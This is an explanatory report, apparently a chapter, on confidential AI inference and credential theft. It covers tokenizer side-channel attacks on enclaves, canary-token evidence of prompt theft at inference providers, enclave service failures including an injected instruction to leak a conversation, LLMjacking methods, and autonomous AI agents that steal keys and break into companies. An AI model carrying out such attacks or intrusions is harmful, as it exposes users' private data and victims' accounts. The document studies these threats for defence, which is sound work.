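The researchers also tested the attack on prompts containing invented personal records. It recovered complete credit card details in 79.2% of cases with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma. Tokenizing a question under observation took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma, so a user would hardly notice the delay.

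The attacker first has to find the table in the enclave's memory by sending prompts of their own. This took about six hours for Llama, but the result stays valid until the program restarts. The accuracy figures assume that this stage succeeded. The test program ran alone on a single processor core and handled one prompt at a time. A busy server that tokenizes many customers' prompts at once would produce a more jumbled record, and the experiment did not measure how much an attacker could recover from it.

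Intel replies in another security notice, *TDXRay* (2026), that programmers can prevent the attack inside the enclave by following its guidance on side channels. This leaves the problem to whoever writes the tokenizer. Hornetz and colleagues agree that software can help in the short term, but also want Intel to change the hardware and let customers switch off the memory-management functions the attack uses.

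### OTRO and the cost of hiding the lookups

The standard software remedy is oblivious RAM, which shuffles data and adds decoy accesses so that an observer can't tell from the access pattern what the program looked up. Hornetz and colleagues found that it made each lookup 53 to 369 times slower, which they considered acceptable for short prompts because a lookup still took only microseconds. Lee and colleagues, who designed OTRO, measured the effect on a whole tokenizer and were less satisfied. A common form of oblivious RAM made the tokenizer about 19 times slower and tripled the average wait for the first token. Moving the tokenizer to the GPU made it 632 times slower.

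Because the tokenizer only reads its tables, OTRO can keep dozens of copies of them on the server, each shuffled in a different secret order. Each copy can serve a limited number of lookups before it needs reshuffling, and the other copies take over while that happens. OTRO also splits a long prompt into chunks so that the processor can tokenize one chunk while the GPU works on the previous one.

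Lee and colleagues tested the protected tokenizer in a TDX virtual machine with an H100. For prompts of about 2,000 words, the wait for the first token roughly doubled, to around 260 milliseconds. At 100,000 words, three of the four models answered 2–4% sooner than with an unprotected tokenizer, because the tokenizer's work overlapped with the GPU's. The fourth, Gemma 3 4B, processes prompts too quickly for the reshuffling to keep up, and its wait stayed 1.4 to 1.9 times as long for prompts beyond 16,000 words. On a busy server, throughput stayed within 2% of the unprotected system. The copies take up 1.2 to 2.4 GB of memory.

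OTRO protects the conversion of text to tokens and back, but not other steps. Some attacks read the token numbers later, from the table that supplies the model's internal representation of each token. *SparSEEty (2026)* extracts tokens through side channels in serving systems that skip parts of the model's calculations to save work.

### What length and timing still reveal

Even with OTRO, the host can see how long a prompt is. Lee and colleagues measured how much this reveals, using a collection of 20,000 real prompts. An attacker who knows only that the prompt is in the collection faces log₂(20,000), or 14.29 bits, of uncertainty. Knowing the length in bytes removes 8.75 bits and leaves 5.54, equivalent to about 47 equally likely candidates.

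The number of table lookups would narrow this to about three candidates, so OTRO adds dummy lookups to round the number up, which restores almost all the lost uncertainty. But for prompts longer than 500 bytes, length alone leaves only about two candidates, because few long prompts in the collection have exactly the same length.

A newly written patient note is at less risk than these figures indicate, because the attacker would have no list that contained it. The figures are more relevant when the attacker wants to confirm which of several known documents a hospital submitted. Lee and colleagues suggest padding requests to a few standard lengths, which wastes some computation.

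Answers can leak in a similar way. If a service sends each token as soon as the model generates it, the size of each encrypted message depends on the length of the token, the number of messages shows how long the answer is, and the intervals between them show how quickly the model is working. The cloud operator, or anyone else watching the network connection, can record all of this without attacking the enclave. A service can pad the messages or send several tokens together, but the user then downloads more data or waits longer for the text to appear.

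## Deployed confidential AI services and what outsiders can check

Most hosted platforms rely on a promise to protect prompts from their own staff. A hospital that buys zero data retention gets a contract term and usually cannot check whether the provider follows it. Enclave services add evidence to the promise by providing a signed statement of what the machine is running and sometimes a public record of the approved software. In November 2026, both kinds of service were found to have leaked prompts.

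### Planted secrets in two million prompts

A canary token is a secret whose only purpose is to raise an alarm when somebody uses it. HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, led a project that planted such tokens in about two million prompts to AI services. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports three breaches at providers, theft of prompts and ignored zero-data-retention settings.

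*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes prompts that each carried a unique web link and fake AWS keys tied to an empty account. Any attempt to log in with the keys could be traced to one prompt. If Dragos had sent a key in a single request to a single provider and someone later tried it, someone had read that request at the provider or downstream of it.

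The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had broken into three inference providers, companies that run models for others, and that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest breach, Dragos had planted a couple of hundred AWS keys during a few short windows in late October, and the attacker took every request sent in those windows. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which suggests that the attacker was copying traffic at the point where it arrived.

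Some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention flag. The provider may still have kept its promise not to store them, because an attacker can copy requests as they arrive.

Other leaks did not require a break-in. On one marketplace for AI services, sellers offered models at the lowest prices, switched on request logging and collected the prompts they received. One seller in France, using a Mac on a home internet connection, manually tried passwords from two of the prompts and then tested several of the planted AWS keys. One of those keys had reached the marketplace through a different router, which forwarded some of its traffic there without telling customers.

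A Chinese AI laboratory that Dragos did not name opened the secret links in more than half of the seeded prompts sent to its models. It also opened the links in about two-thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero data retention. The same program opened links from prompts sent to American hosts that resold the laboratory's models, so choosing an American host did not keep the links from the laboratory.

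### OpenRouter's response

Many of the affected requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' prompts to a pool of outside providers. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company removed three providers and withdrew the zero-data-retention label from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model. Some of the 125 were removed only as a precaution, so the number does not measure how many violated the zero-retention promise. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company now requires "appropriate assurances and validation" before restoring the label, and it is adapting the canary method to run its own continuous checks.

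MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, replied on 24 November with a partial admission. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) reports that a MiniMax security system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in a security log and automatically opened some of them. OpenRouter had marked some of these requests for zero data retention. MiniMax switched the system off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the logged addresses. It said that, apart from the opened links, it had found no disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties in the requests it examined.

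Its explanation shows how loosely companies can read the term. A security team may treat a log of suspicious links as separate from the prompts, but a private link to a patient's scan is itself confidential. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) cites a plainer failure. The software company Notion disclosed that Fireworks AI, one of its suppliers, had retained data despite a contract for zero data retention.

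OpenRouter's customers can restrict each request to endpoints with the label. Opting out of training in the account settings is weaker, because it excludes providers that train on customers' data but not those that only store it.

### What a canary token cannot prove

The tokens are strong evidence that somebody read a prompt, but weaker evidence of who read it, how long a copy lasted and whether the provider kept it on purpose.

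| What Dragos observed | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tried a key that Dragos had sent once, to one provider | Somebody obtained the request at or beyond that provider | Whether the provider stored the request or an intruder copied it in passing |
| A laboratory's program opened a link | The program extracted the link from the prompt | Whether anyone kept the rest of the prompt |
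| Someone posted a link in a work chat 24 days after Dragos sent it | A copy of the prompt had survived for 24 days | Which company along the route had kept it |
| Nobody used a token | Nothing certain | Whether somebody stored the prompt and left the token alone |

The clearest evidence that the prompt was retained comes from Feishu, a Chinese workplace chat app. Somebody posted the secret link there, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link to the provider, so whoever posted the whole link must have seen a stored copy of the prompt.

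An untouched token is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen the prompts. Suppose a thief steals 200 prompts, each containing a planted key, and independently has a 1% chance of trying each key. The chance that the thief triggers no alarm is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A company that copies prompts to train a model, and never tries the keys or opens the links, would trigger no alarm however many tokens Dragos planted.

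Seeded prompts may also attract more attention than ordinary ones, because security systems look for links and passwords. A program that opens links in seeded prompts might ignore a plain description of a patient's symptoms. The share of links opened is therefore not an estimate of the share of all prompts that somebody read. Dragos considers it almost certain that the thieves also copied real customers' requests, because providers processed them alongside the seeded ones, but the tokens cannot be used to count them.

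### How a public log of permitted software works

An enclave service tries to give the hospital evidence before the hospital sends anything. Attestation shows that a machine runs software with a certain measurement, but the hospital still needs to know which measurements to accept. If the operator supplies the list of accepted measurements, it could target one customer with a list that includes the measurement of a version that copies prompts.

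A public append-only log makes this harder. The operator must enter the measurement of each release in the log, and nobody can alter or remove an entry without detection. The log is usually a Merkle tree. It hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left, so changing any entry changes the root.

The hospital's software does not need to download the whole log to check one release. In a log of eight releases, for example, three hashes are enough to prove that release 3 is present:

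1. The software hashes release 3 and combines the result with the hash of release 4.
2. It combines that result with the hash that covers releases 1 and 2.
3. It combines that result with the hash that covers releases 5 to 8, and compares the outcome with the signed root.

Proving that an entry is in a log of a million entries takes only about 20 hashes, because each step halves the number of entries left. A similar proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without rewriting it. The log's operator could still show the hospital one root and everyone else another, so outside parties have to compare the roots they receive.

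The user's device obtains the machine's attestation, looks for the measurement in the log, and encrypts the prompt with that machine's public key only if it finds a match. A machine whose software is missing from the log may receive the ciphertext but cannot decrypt it.

An operator can still approve harmful software, but doing so leaves a permanent public record in the log. That record is useful only if someone examines the software behind each entry.

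### Five services compared

Apple opened its Private Cloud Compute service to outside inspection in 2024, and the other operators in the table followed with similar approaches. The table lists what each operator described when it launched or previewed its service.

| Service | Hardware | What outsiders can inspect | How the client refuses a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute (2024) | Apple's own server chips | A public log, the software image of every production release, and source code for some security components | The device encrypts only for machines whose measurements are in the log |
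| Microsoft confidential inferencing on Azure (2024 preview) | AMD processors with NVIDIA H100 GPUs | A ledger of approved software, open to auditors | The client encrypts with a key that a key service releases only to approved machines |
| Meta Private Processing for WhatsApp (2025) | AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs | Measurements in a log that a third party keeps | The app compares the attestation with the log |
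| Google Private AI Compute (2025) | AMD processors with Google's TPU chips | An outside audit report and some open-source attestation code | The client checks the server's attestation before it sends data |
| Cohere Model Vault (2026) | Intel or AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs | Attestation reports; the serving code is to follow | The customer checks the attestation report |

Apple gives outsiders the most to examine. It promised to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, released a virtual environment in which researchers can run the images on a Mac, and offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. But most of the code is available only in compiled form, which is harder to study than source code. Apple also makes the chips, the operating system and the user's device, so a hospital that distrusts Apple as a whole would have no independent manufacturer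 to rely on.

Apple and Meta route requests through relays run by other companies, which hide the user's network address from the service. This makes it difficult for an insider who has compromised one machine to steer a particular person's requests to it. The relays supplement attestation, because a forged attestation is most useful to an attacker who can also choose whose data arrives.

Trail of Bits, which audited Private Processing before launch, found that the virtual machine loaded some settings after it had taken its measurement. A malicious operator could have used those settings to run extra code without changing the measurement that users' phones check. Meta fixed the flaw, but Trail of Bits missed the relay attack on the service's attested TLS.

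NCC Group reviewed Google's service in 2025 and reported a timing leak in the relay that hides users' addresses, and flaws in the attestation code that could interrupt the service. Google judged the leak low risk because many people use the relay at once. NCC Group concluded that the design limits the risk of outsiders or rogue employees reading the data, but not the risk of Google as an organisation deciding to read it.

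Microsoft's preview covered Whisper, a model that turns speech into text. Before sending a recording, the client fetches a public key and evidence that the key service is running in an enclave. The service releases the matching private key only to virtual machines that satisfy its published policy. The client therefore does not need to check each GPU machine, but it must trust the key service's policy and the code that enforces it.

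Cohere added enclaves to Model Vault, its service for customers who want dedicated machines, on 16 September 2026. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) quotes a Cohere director who says that neither the company nor the cloud provider can read customers' data, and that every answer comes with an attestation report. Cohere registers the approved measurements with Intel's attestation service, which checks the machine against them when it starts. Kerner could not establish whether a fresh check also takes place for each request, so the report attached to each answer might only repeat the result from startup.

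Cohere plans to publish the code that serves its models so that auditors can confirm it does not log prompts. Until Cohere publishes it, Intel can confirm that Cohere's approved software is running, but customers have to trust Cohere's description of what that software does.

### Failures at enclave services

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) traces two 2026 intrusions at smaller enclave services to ordinary software and settings. The intruders did not need the interposers or careful processor measurements used in the laboratory attacks on enclaves.

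Phala, which sells only enclave-based services, appears to have been one of the three providers OpenRouter removed. OpenRouter has not named them, and Miller relies on a post on X, but OpenRouter's public statistics show that it sent Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day until 11 November and none afterwards. The attackers used a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave to reach a server that was running in a developer bypass mode. An open-source developer had earlier reported a similar problem, in which Phala's live traffic passed through software left in bypass mode.

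An intruder got inside the protected boundary of NEAR AI's service. NEAR AI's servers ran the serving program SGLang, which has an administrative function that accepts new model weights and can run data it receives as code. The function is meant to require a password, but NEAR AI had never set one. A flaw in NEAR AI's proxy, the program that receives outside requests, let the intruder reach the function. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could have observed requests on that server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode.

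The attestation would have looked correct throughout, because the approved software itself contained the flaw. The intruder also downloaded chat histories from 18 AI agents that NEAR AI ran on an older system outside any enclave. A customer who sees an attestation for one part of a service may not know which other parts lack one.

Outside review of published software images nearly prevented the attack on NEAR AI. A company called teemoon, which makes an app for the service, reviewed dozens of the images. In August it noted that the administrative functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy kept outsiders away from them. It did not notice that one of the functions could run code, or that the proxy had a security hole. Outsiders could see the missing password months before anyone exploited it, but nobody was obliged to act on what they found.

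Venice, which resells access to enclave services, had a flaw in how answers return to users. The user's app encrypts the prompt for the enclave and sends it with a public key that the enclave should use to encrypt the answer. This key travels outside the encrypted part of the message, and Venice's server rewrites the field that contains it on every request. Anyone who controlled that server could substitute their own key and read the answer. The researcher KTibow, who reported the flaw, added that an intermediary could insert an instruction to repeat everything said so far, which would also expose the conversation.

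Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had missed the problem in the same code. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, a 2025 review of dstack, the toolkit they build on. No enclave service Miller knows of pays people who find flaws in it.

Phala, an enclave service, was one of three providers removed from OpenRouter, although enclave services account for at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. Three cases are too few to show that enclave services leak more often than other providers. Enclave services also publish more evidence, which makes their mistakes easier to reconstruct.

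### Proving what the software does

Kang's research group audited six enclave-based AI systems and found nine recurring kinds of failure. In some cases, the attestation check passed even though the service ran a model the customer had not approved. In others, the check did not cover the settings that control how the model generates its answer, or lacked evidence that the processor and the GPU had worked on the same request. TEE.fail used a forged attestation to exploit this last gap.

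Passing every check also does not rule out a program that logs prompts, and reviewers who read the code can miss an unusual sequence of events. Kang therefore proposes mathematical proofs about the software itself, and presents two experimental systems:

- Bastion starts from llama2.c, a compact existing program for running Llama 2 models. Its proof shows that the compiled program cannot create, change or delete files, and can write only to one private channel. Whatever reads from that channel still has to be trustworthy.
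- Verity is a new service built around the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Its proof shows that each successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns through the encrypted channel of the client that asked. This would rule out the kind of mix-up in which one user receives an answer meant for another.

The proofs cover every possible run of the program within their assumptions, which no audit can do. But both systems are far simpler than widely used serving programs such as vLLM, and each change to the code could require a new proof.

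### Protecting the model owner's weights

Enclaves can also keep a developer's weights from the operator of the machines. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, recommended that developers keep fewer copies of their weights, restrict who can reach them, and use confidential computing to protect them while in use. To defend against the most capable states, it called for special hardware that would hold the weights and release only the model's answers. These were proposals, made when confidential GPUs were new.

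Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, described a fuller design in their 2025 paper *Confidential Inference Systems*. The weights and prompts stay encrypted until they reach an attested machine. For AI chips that have no confidential mode, a protected virtual machine on the processor decrypts the data and passes it to the chip. A small trusted program, the loader, allows only code signed by the developer's secure build system to run there. This guards against an employee who has access to the servers but cannot approve a release. The chip and the link to it are still less secure than they would be with a confidential GPU.

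The paper describes a design and its risks but doesn't document what Anthropic runs. When Anthropic announced stronger security for its model weights in May 2025, the measures it listed as deployed included two-person approval for sensitive access and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Bandwidth limits slow theft because the weights are so large. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters occupies about a terabyte, which would take over 11 days to copy at one megabyte per second.

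OpenAI had also published a white paper on private inference, and Miller reports that the company said in November 2026 that it was testing such a system. This does not show that OpenAI's ordinary traffic or its weights are inside enclaves. Google went further in 2025, when it began to offer its Gemini models on servers in customers' own buildings, with confidential computing to protect both the customer's prompts and Google's weights. Google has a clear reason to use enclaves there, because it has to put its weights on a machine that somebody else controls.

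Outsiders can check much less about how well weights are protected than about how well prompts are. A hospital can refuse to send its notes until it sees an acceptable attestation, which protects those notes whatever else the operator does. But an attestation for one server does not show whether the developer keeps another copy of the weights on an ordinary training cluster or a researcher's machine, where someone could steal the model even if the attested server is secure. Only the developer can account for every copy.

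## Incident reports on hijacked model accounts

Enclaves do not protect an account from a thief who holds a working key. Investigators have learned the methods of these thieves, known as LLMjackers, from victims who called for help, decoy systems that attract attackers, and files that attackers left exposed on their own servers.

### The case that gave LLMjacking its name

The security company Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes attackers who broke into a server through a 2021 flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. They copied cloud credentials from the server and used them to try to reach Claude models. Their script could check credentials for ten AI services, including Bedrock, Azure, Vertex AI and OpenAI.

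Sysdig estimated that such a theft could cost the account's owner more than $46,000 a day. This was a worst case worked out from AWS's prices and usage limits for Claude 2, not a bill that a victim had received:

- One region: 500,000 tokens a minute at $0.016 per 1,000 tokens is $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day
- Four regions: 4 × $11,520 = $46,080 a day

The price is the midpoint between $0.008 for input and $0.024 for output. Thieves who sent long prompts and received short answers would cost the owner closer to $23,000, and those who did the reverse closer to $69,000. Either would require running at AWS's limit in four regions around the clock. That would also use up the owner's allowance, so the owner's programs could no longer call the model.

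Brucato considered two motives, reselling the access and extracting the models' training data. The evidence for resale was stronger, since some requests carried the signature of OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that lets many people share a pool of model accounts without seeing the keys. Later in 2024, according to CyberInsider, Sysdig found that most of the thieves' prompts were for role-playing conversations. Much of the early demand therefore seems to have come from people who wanted entertainment rather than help committing crimes.

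### From a leaked key to the bill

The theft of a model account begins with an exposed credential. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, lists the kinds that Google has seen thieves use: model API keys, cloud access keys, keys that belong to programs rather than people, GitHub tokens, and tokens from logged-in sessions.

The security company Fortinet described a typical case in September 2026. Red Sky Alliance, which republished Fortinet's account, traces the break-in to a leaked long-lived AWS key. *AWSの漏洩したアクセスキーを悪用しAmazon Bedrockを不正利用 AIモデル料金を被害者負担にする「LLMjacking」* (三村, 2026) reports that the key had full administrator rights. The intruder used it to run paid Bedrock models at the owner's expense. Unlike a temporary credential, which expires by itself, a long-lived key works until somebody revokes it.

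Some thieves persuade people to hand over access. *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's summary of recent cases, describes a fake sign-up page for an AI users' group. The page sent employees to the real AI provider's site and asked them to paste back a block of technical text. The text contained a live login token, so the thieves needed neither the password nor the code from the employee's phone.

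The thief then finds out what the credential can access. In the 2024 case, the thieves sent a deliberately invalid request, so that the type of error would show whether the key could call the model, without the model actually running. They also checked whether the owner kept an invocation log. According to its documentation, OAI Reverse Proxy will not use an AWS key with logging switched on, for the sake of "privacy". Thieves who follow this rule use only accounts with logging off, which leaves investigators with less evidence.

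Intruders can use a limited credential to gain broader access. In a later case, Sysdig found that an intruder took credentials from publicly readable storage on AWS and injected code into one of the victim's small cloud programs to gain more rights. The intruder then operated through 19 separate identities in the account. eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* adds that the intruder created new keys and a spare administrator account, which would have preserved access after the owner revoked the original credentials. The intruder called Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Amazon Titan models through Bedrock. The owner had left invocation logging off, so no invocation log recorded the intruder's prompts.

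Brucato notes that account owners at the time had to request access to Bedrock models before anyone could use them, but AWS usually granted the requests quickly, and some automatically. An intruder with enough permissions could therefore enable a model the owner had never used. An owner who had never used Bedrock might also have no reason to watch its charges.

### The bills in Google's cases

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, draws on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that the cases involved several cloud companies and model providers. The victims were in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region, and worked in finance, retail, technology and transport.

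In some cases, Mandiant observed fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, more than twice Sysdig's worst case from 2024. At some organisations, the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves' access.

At that rate an owner loses over $4,000 an hour. If a theft starts at 8 p.m. and the finance department sees the charges at 8 a.m. the next day, the thieves have already spent about $50,000. Google contrasts this with cryptojacking, in which thieves mine cryptocurrency on a victim's machines and the cost builds up gradually.

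These figures don't indicate what a typical victim pays, because they are the upper end of Mandiant's cases and an organisation is more likely to hire outside investigators over a bill of $1 million than one of $1,000. They are also charges rather than final losses, since a cloud company may waive part of a fraudulent bill.

### Mixers, resellers and Jet Night

Google found that thieves had begun to specialise. Some break in and collect credentials, while others run what Google calls "LLM mixers", services that pool stolen keys and resell access to the models. A mixer uses one of its keys to forward a customer's prompt to the model, then returns the answer. If a victim revokes that key, the mixer can switch to another.

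One such service, Jet Night, sells an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that Google believes the service runs on stolen keys. Heaton says this view is based partly on an incident in which an attacker used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or over 17 a second, to power Jet Night. Heaton adds that Jet Night has acknowledged outages on its public channel, and that Google thinks they happen when victims notice the theft and revoke their keys.

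The low price also suggests stolen access. A reseller that paid for $100,000 of model use in one day would need almost 1,700 customers' monthly fees to cover that day. But price alone is weak evidence, because a low price can have other explanations. The cheap marketplace sellers that Dragos caught were collecting their customers' prompts, and a reseller could also pass off a cheap model as an expensive one. The calls that Mandiant traced to stolen keys are much stronger evidence.

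Jet Night's operators could also collect their customers' prompts. An employee who bought a cheap subscription to summarise patient notes would hand those notes to the mixer.

The security company Pillar Security had already described a similar division of labour in a finding it named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Decoy servers had recorded attacks on exposed AI systems in December 2025 and January 2026. Techzine describes a supply chain in which scanners look for exposed systems and others validate and sell the access. According to Red Sky Alliance, the operation's marketplace offered access to more than 30 model providers and did business on the chat services Telegram and Discord. Microsoft has also taken legal action against a group it calls Storm-2139 over the resale of access to its AI service.

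This market draws on exposed systems as well as stolen keys. Some companies run a model on their own machine and leave it open to the internet without a password. A stranger who uses it steals computing time and may slow the service down, but no model provider bills the owner for each token. Google's figures for daily charges therefore do not apply to the attacks that Pillar's decoys recorded.

### Gateways that hold many keys

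A company that uses several AI providers may run a gateway, a program that passes each request from the company's own software to the right provider. The gateway needs a key for every provider, so one break-in can give a thief all the keys.

The installation examples for LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, include an administrator key, "sk-1234", which some operators never replaced. The security company Wiz tried this key on gateways on the open internet. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that gateways accepting the key exposed their keys for AI providers, and that in Wiz's tests the access extended to cloud accounts.

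LiteLLM's developers made a mistake of their own in May 2026, when they accidentally published the master key to an internal tool. They noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports what followed in October:

1. An attacker used the old key to enter the internal tool and took a token that gave control of LiteLLM's code repositories.
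2. The attacker published a version of LiteLLM containing software that steals credentials. It stayed on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, for about two hours.
3. Within about four and a half hours of publishing it, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they could reach.

The interval is short enough that a company that installed the package in the morning could have had an attacker in its Bedrock account by the afternoon. This report is unusually credible because part of it comes from LiteLLM's developers, who had to admit an embarrassing error, and because Wiz investigated the attack separately.

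Intruders also use the machine a gateway runs on. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described three break-ins at different kinds of AI systems. In one, the intruder collected secrets from a running LiteLLM gateway, copied data from its database and installed a cryptocurrency miner. Microsoft thinks the intruder probably got in by exploiting flaws in the gateway, which was open to the internet.

### Agents that steal the keys they run on

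Amazon's threat intelligence team watches for attacks with a worldwide network of decoys called MadPot. In a report for the team published on 13 November 2026, Moses describes requests that MadPot captured between 3 October and 5 November from AI agents built on ARTEX, an open-source security testing tool. The requests contained the agents' working memory, including notes on attacks in progress.

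According to Heaton, the decoys that received these requests looked like AI services, which probably explains why the agents revealed so much. A language model does not remember earlier calls, so an agent has to send the relevant notes with each new request. If an agent mistakes a decoy for a model it can use, it sends those notes to the investigators.

In the largest campaign, the agents used stolen AI keys to pay for the models that ran them, and searched for more keys. GameBusiness.jp's *AI攻撃エージェントの「作業メモ」をAmazonのハニーポットが捕捉* (2026) reports that they looked in public code on GitHub and in the package libraries NPM and PyPI. They also tried and failed to forge identity documents to pass providers' customer checks. Amazon has moderate confidence that a group linked to China was responsible.

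Heaton adds that the agents graded each key by whether it worked and what it gave access to, and gave a low grade to any that had been public for more than 30 days. A key that has been public for a month may already have been revoked, or other thieves may have used up its allowance. LiteLLM's master key still worked after about five months, so owners cannot rely on thieves ignoring long-exposed keys.

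The agents also targeted programs that hold other people's keys, including LiteLLM and the AI application builder Dify, according to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*. The report notes that its evidence comes from decoys rather than a victim's investigation. That evidence therefore shows the agents' methods and intentions better than the damage they did.

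ARTEX users do not always need stolen keys. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert published the same day as Amazon's report, explains that ARTEX has no model of its own and relies on outside providers. On the attackers' systems that investigators examined, Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, partly because they cost little. Attackers have less reason to steal access to a cheap model if they can pay for it. Stolen keys matter more for expensive models, for attackers who want to hide who is paying, and for anyone who plans to resell the keys.

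The FBI reports that some attackers using ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX's developer removed the original code in October, after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. In early November, researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers, who the developer said were the tool's intended users.

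### The attempt on Perplexity

On 2 December 2026, the AI search company Perplexity described an autonomous agent that had spent two weeks trying to steal credentials from the company. The attacker wanted access to Bedrock but did not get it, according to *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026).

The attacker opened a few disposable accounts in late October and probed quietly at first. On 2 November the agent began fast sweeps, the largest of which sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It tried to trick Perplexity's servers into contacting the cloud's metadata service, which gives credentials to programs running on a cloud machine, but Perplexity's checks on outgoing addresses blocked this. The agent also guessed more than 3,300 file names in the company's cloud storage over 14 hours but opened no private files. To avoid blocks, the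 attacker rotated through more than 40 email accounts and about 290 proxy addresses.

Perplexity says its agent platform, Perplexity Computer, detected the probing in the application logs and alerted the security team. The company has an interest in crediting a product it sells, but sweeps of this size would be hard to miss. The case also provides limited evidence about LLMjacking, because an attacker searching for a key makes thousands of failed requests, while one who already has a working key may make none.

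While the attack was still under way, investigators found the attacker's server, where more than 10,000 files were publicly accessible. The files showed that the agent ran on Cairn, another open-source tool for testing security, which records what its agents learn and uses it to give them new tasks. In one campaign, a single agent created 276 further tasks over 19.5 hours. It marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends and later used 19 of them as starting points for new attempts.

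The files also pointed to break-ins at two other companies. At one, the agent found a customer's login token that developers had deleted from the code but not from its version history. The token still worked, and the agent used it to take administrator control of that customer's workspace. Perplexity notified both companies but did not name them.

The events at these two companies are less certain than those at Perplexity, which could check its own logs. An agent's notes record what it concluded, and AI agents can be wrong about what they have achieved. In the case where an intruder used 19 AWS identities, the intruder's AI apparently tried to use nonexistent AWS accounts and cited a nonexistent code repository. Logs from the two companies would show what happened, but outsiders have not seen them.

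### Theft of computing power

An intruder may want a hijacked account more for its computing power than for access to models. The intruder with 19 identities also started GPU machines on the victim's account to train a model. In such cases, the account owner pays for machine time instead of tokens, and the intruder can keep whatever the machines produce, including a trained model.

An attacker who hijacks a SageMaker or Azure Machine Learning account can use its computing power to mine cryptocurrency. In 2023, a cryptomining operation called AMBERSQUID used SageMaker and other AWS services. Mining software on a training platform makes no model calls, so it would not appear in an invocation log. The account owner would have to notice the unfamiliar machines or their cost.

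Intruders who hijack a machine connected to a model do not always use the model. In July 2026, the security company Darktrace described how attackers hijacked an AI gateway connected to Bedrock. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked*, reports that they used it to mine cryptocurrency. Mining pays the thief directly, while model access is worth money only to someone who can use it or find a buyer. Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking in future, and a mature resale market would make that choice easier. In mid-2026, some intruders still chose to mine, as in the Darktrace case and Microsoft's LiteLLM case.

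### Why nobody knows how common it is

To work out how often LLMjacking happens, researchers would need to know how many accounts have access to models and how many of them thieves have used. Neither number is public. The published counts measure other things:

| Published count | What it measures | Why it is not a count of victims |
|---|---|---|
| A tenfold rise by July 2024 (Sysdig) | Model requests by thieves | A few busy resellers could account for it |
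| 35,000 attack sessions (Pillar Security) | Contacts with decoys, about 972 a day | One attacker can make thousands |
| About 49,000 downloads (Wiz) | Copies of the malicious LiteLLM package | One company's automated systems may download many copies |
| 294 of 3,074 gateways (Wiz) | Exposed LiteLLM gateways that accepted the example key | An unlocked gateway has not necessarily been robbed |

Only the last row has a denominator, which gives a rate of 9.6%. That rate applies only to LiteLLM gateways that anyone on the internet could reach. Gateways on private networks are not among the 3,074, and the companies that run them may also be more careful about passwords.

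Public reports of hijacked accounts probably understate how many thefts occur and overstate how much the average theft costs. A small theft can go unnoticed in a large company's normal spending, and a company that does notice may revoke the key, settle the bill with its provider and tell nobody.

Most of the investigators also sell security products or services, so they have reason to choose striking cases and to describe the danger as growing. In its first report, Sysdig recommends its own product for detecting the thieves' probes, and Google invites readers of its report to contact Mandiant. Sysdig has since called LLMjacking "the new cryptomining", but its data on requests cannot establish that claim.

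The reporting companies' commercial interests give less reason to doubt their basic account of how the theft works. Competing companies, using victims' records, decoys and attackers' own files, describe much the same sequence, in which attackers steal credentials, test what they unlock, and then use or resell them. The platform operators are best placed to establish how often this happens, because they hold the usage and billing records for every account.

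## Captured tools, decoy keys and the log entries that reveal misuse

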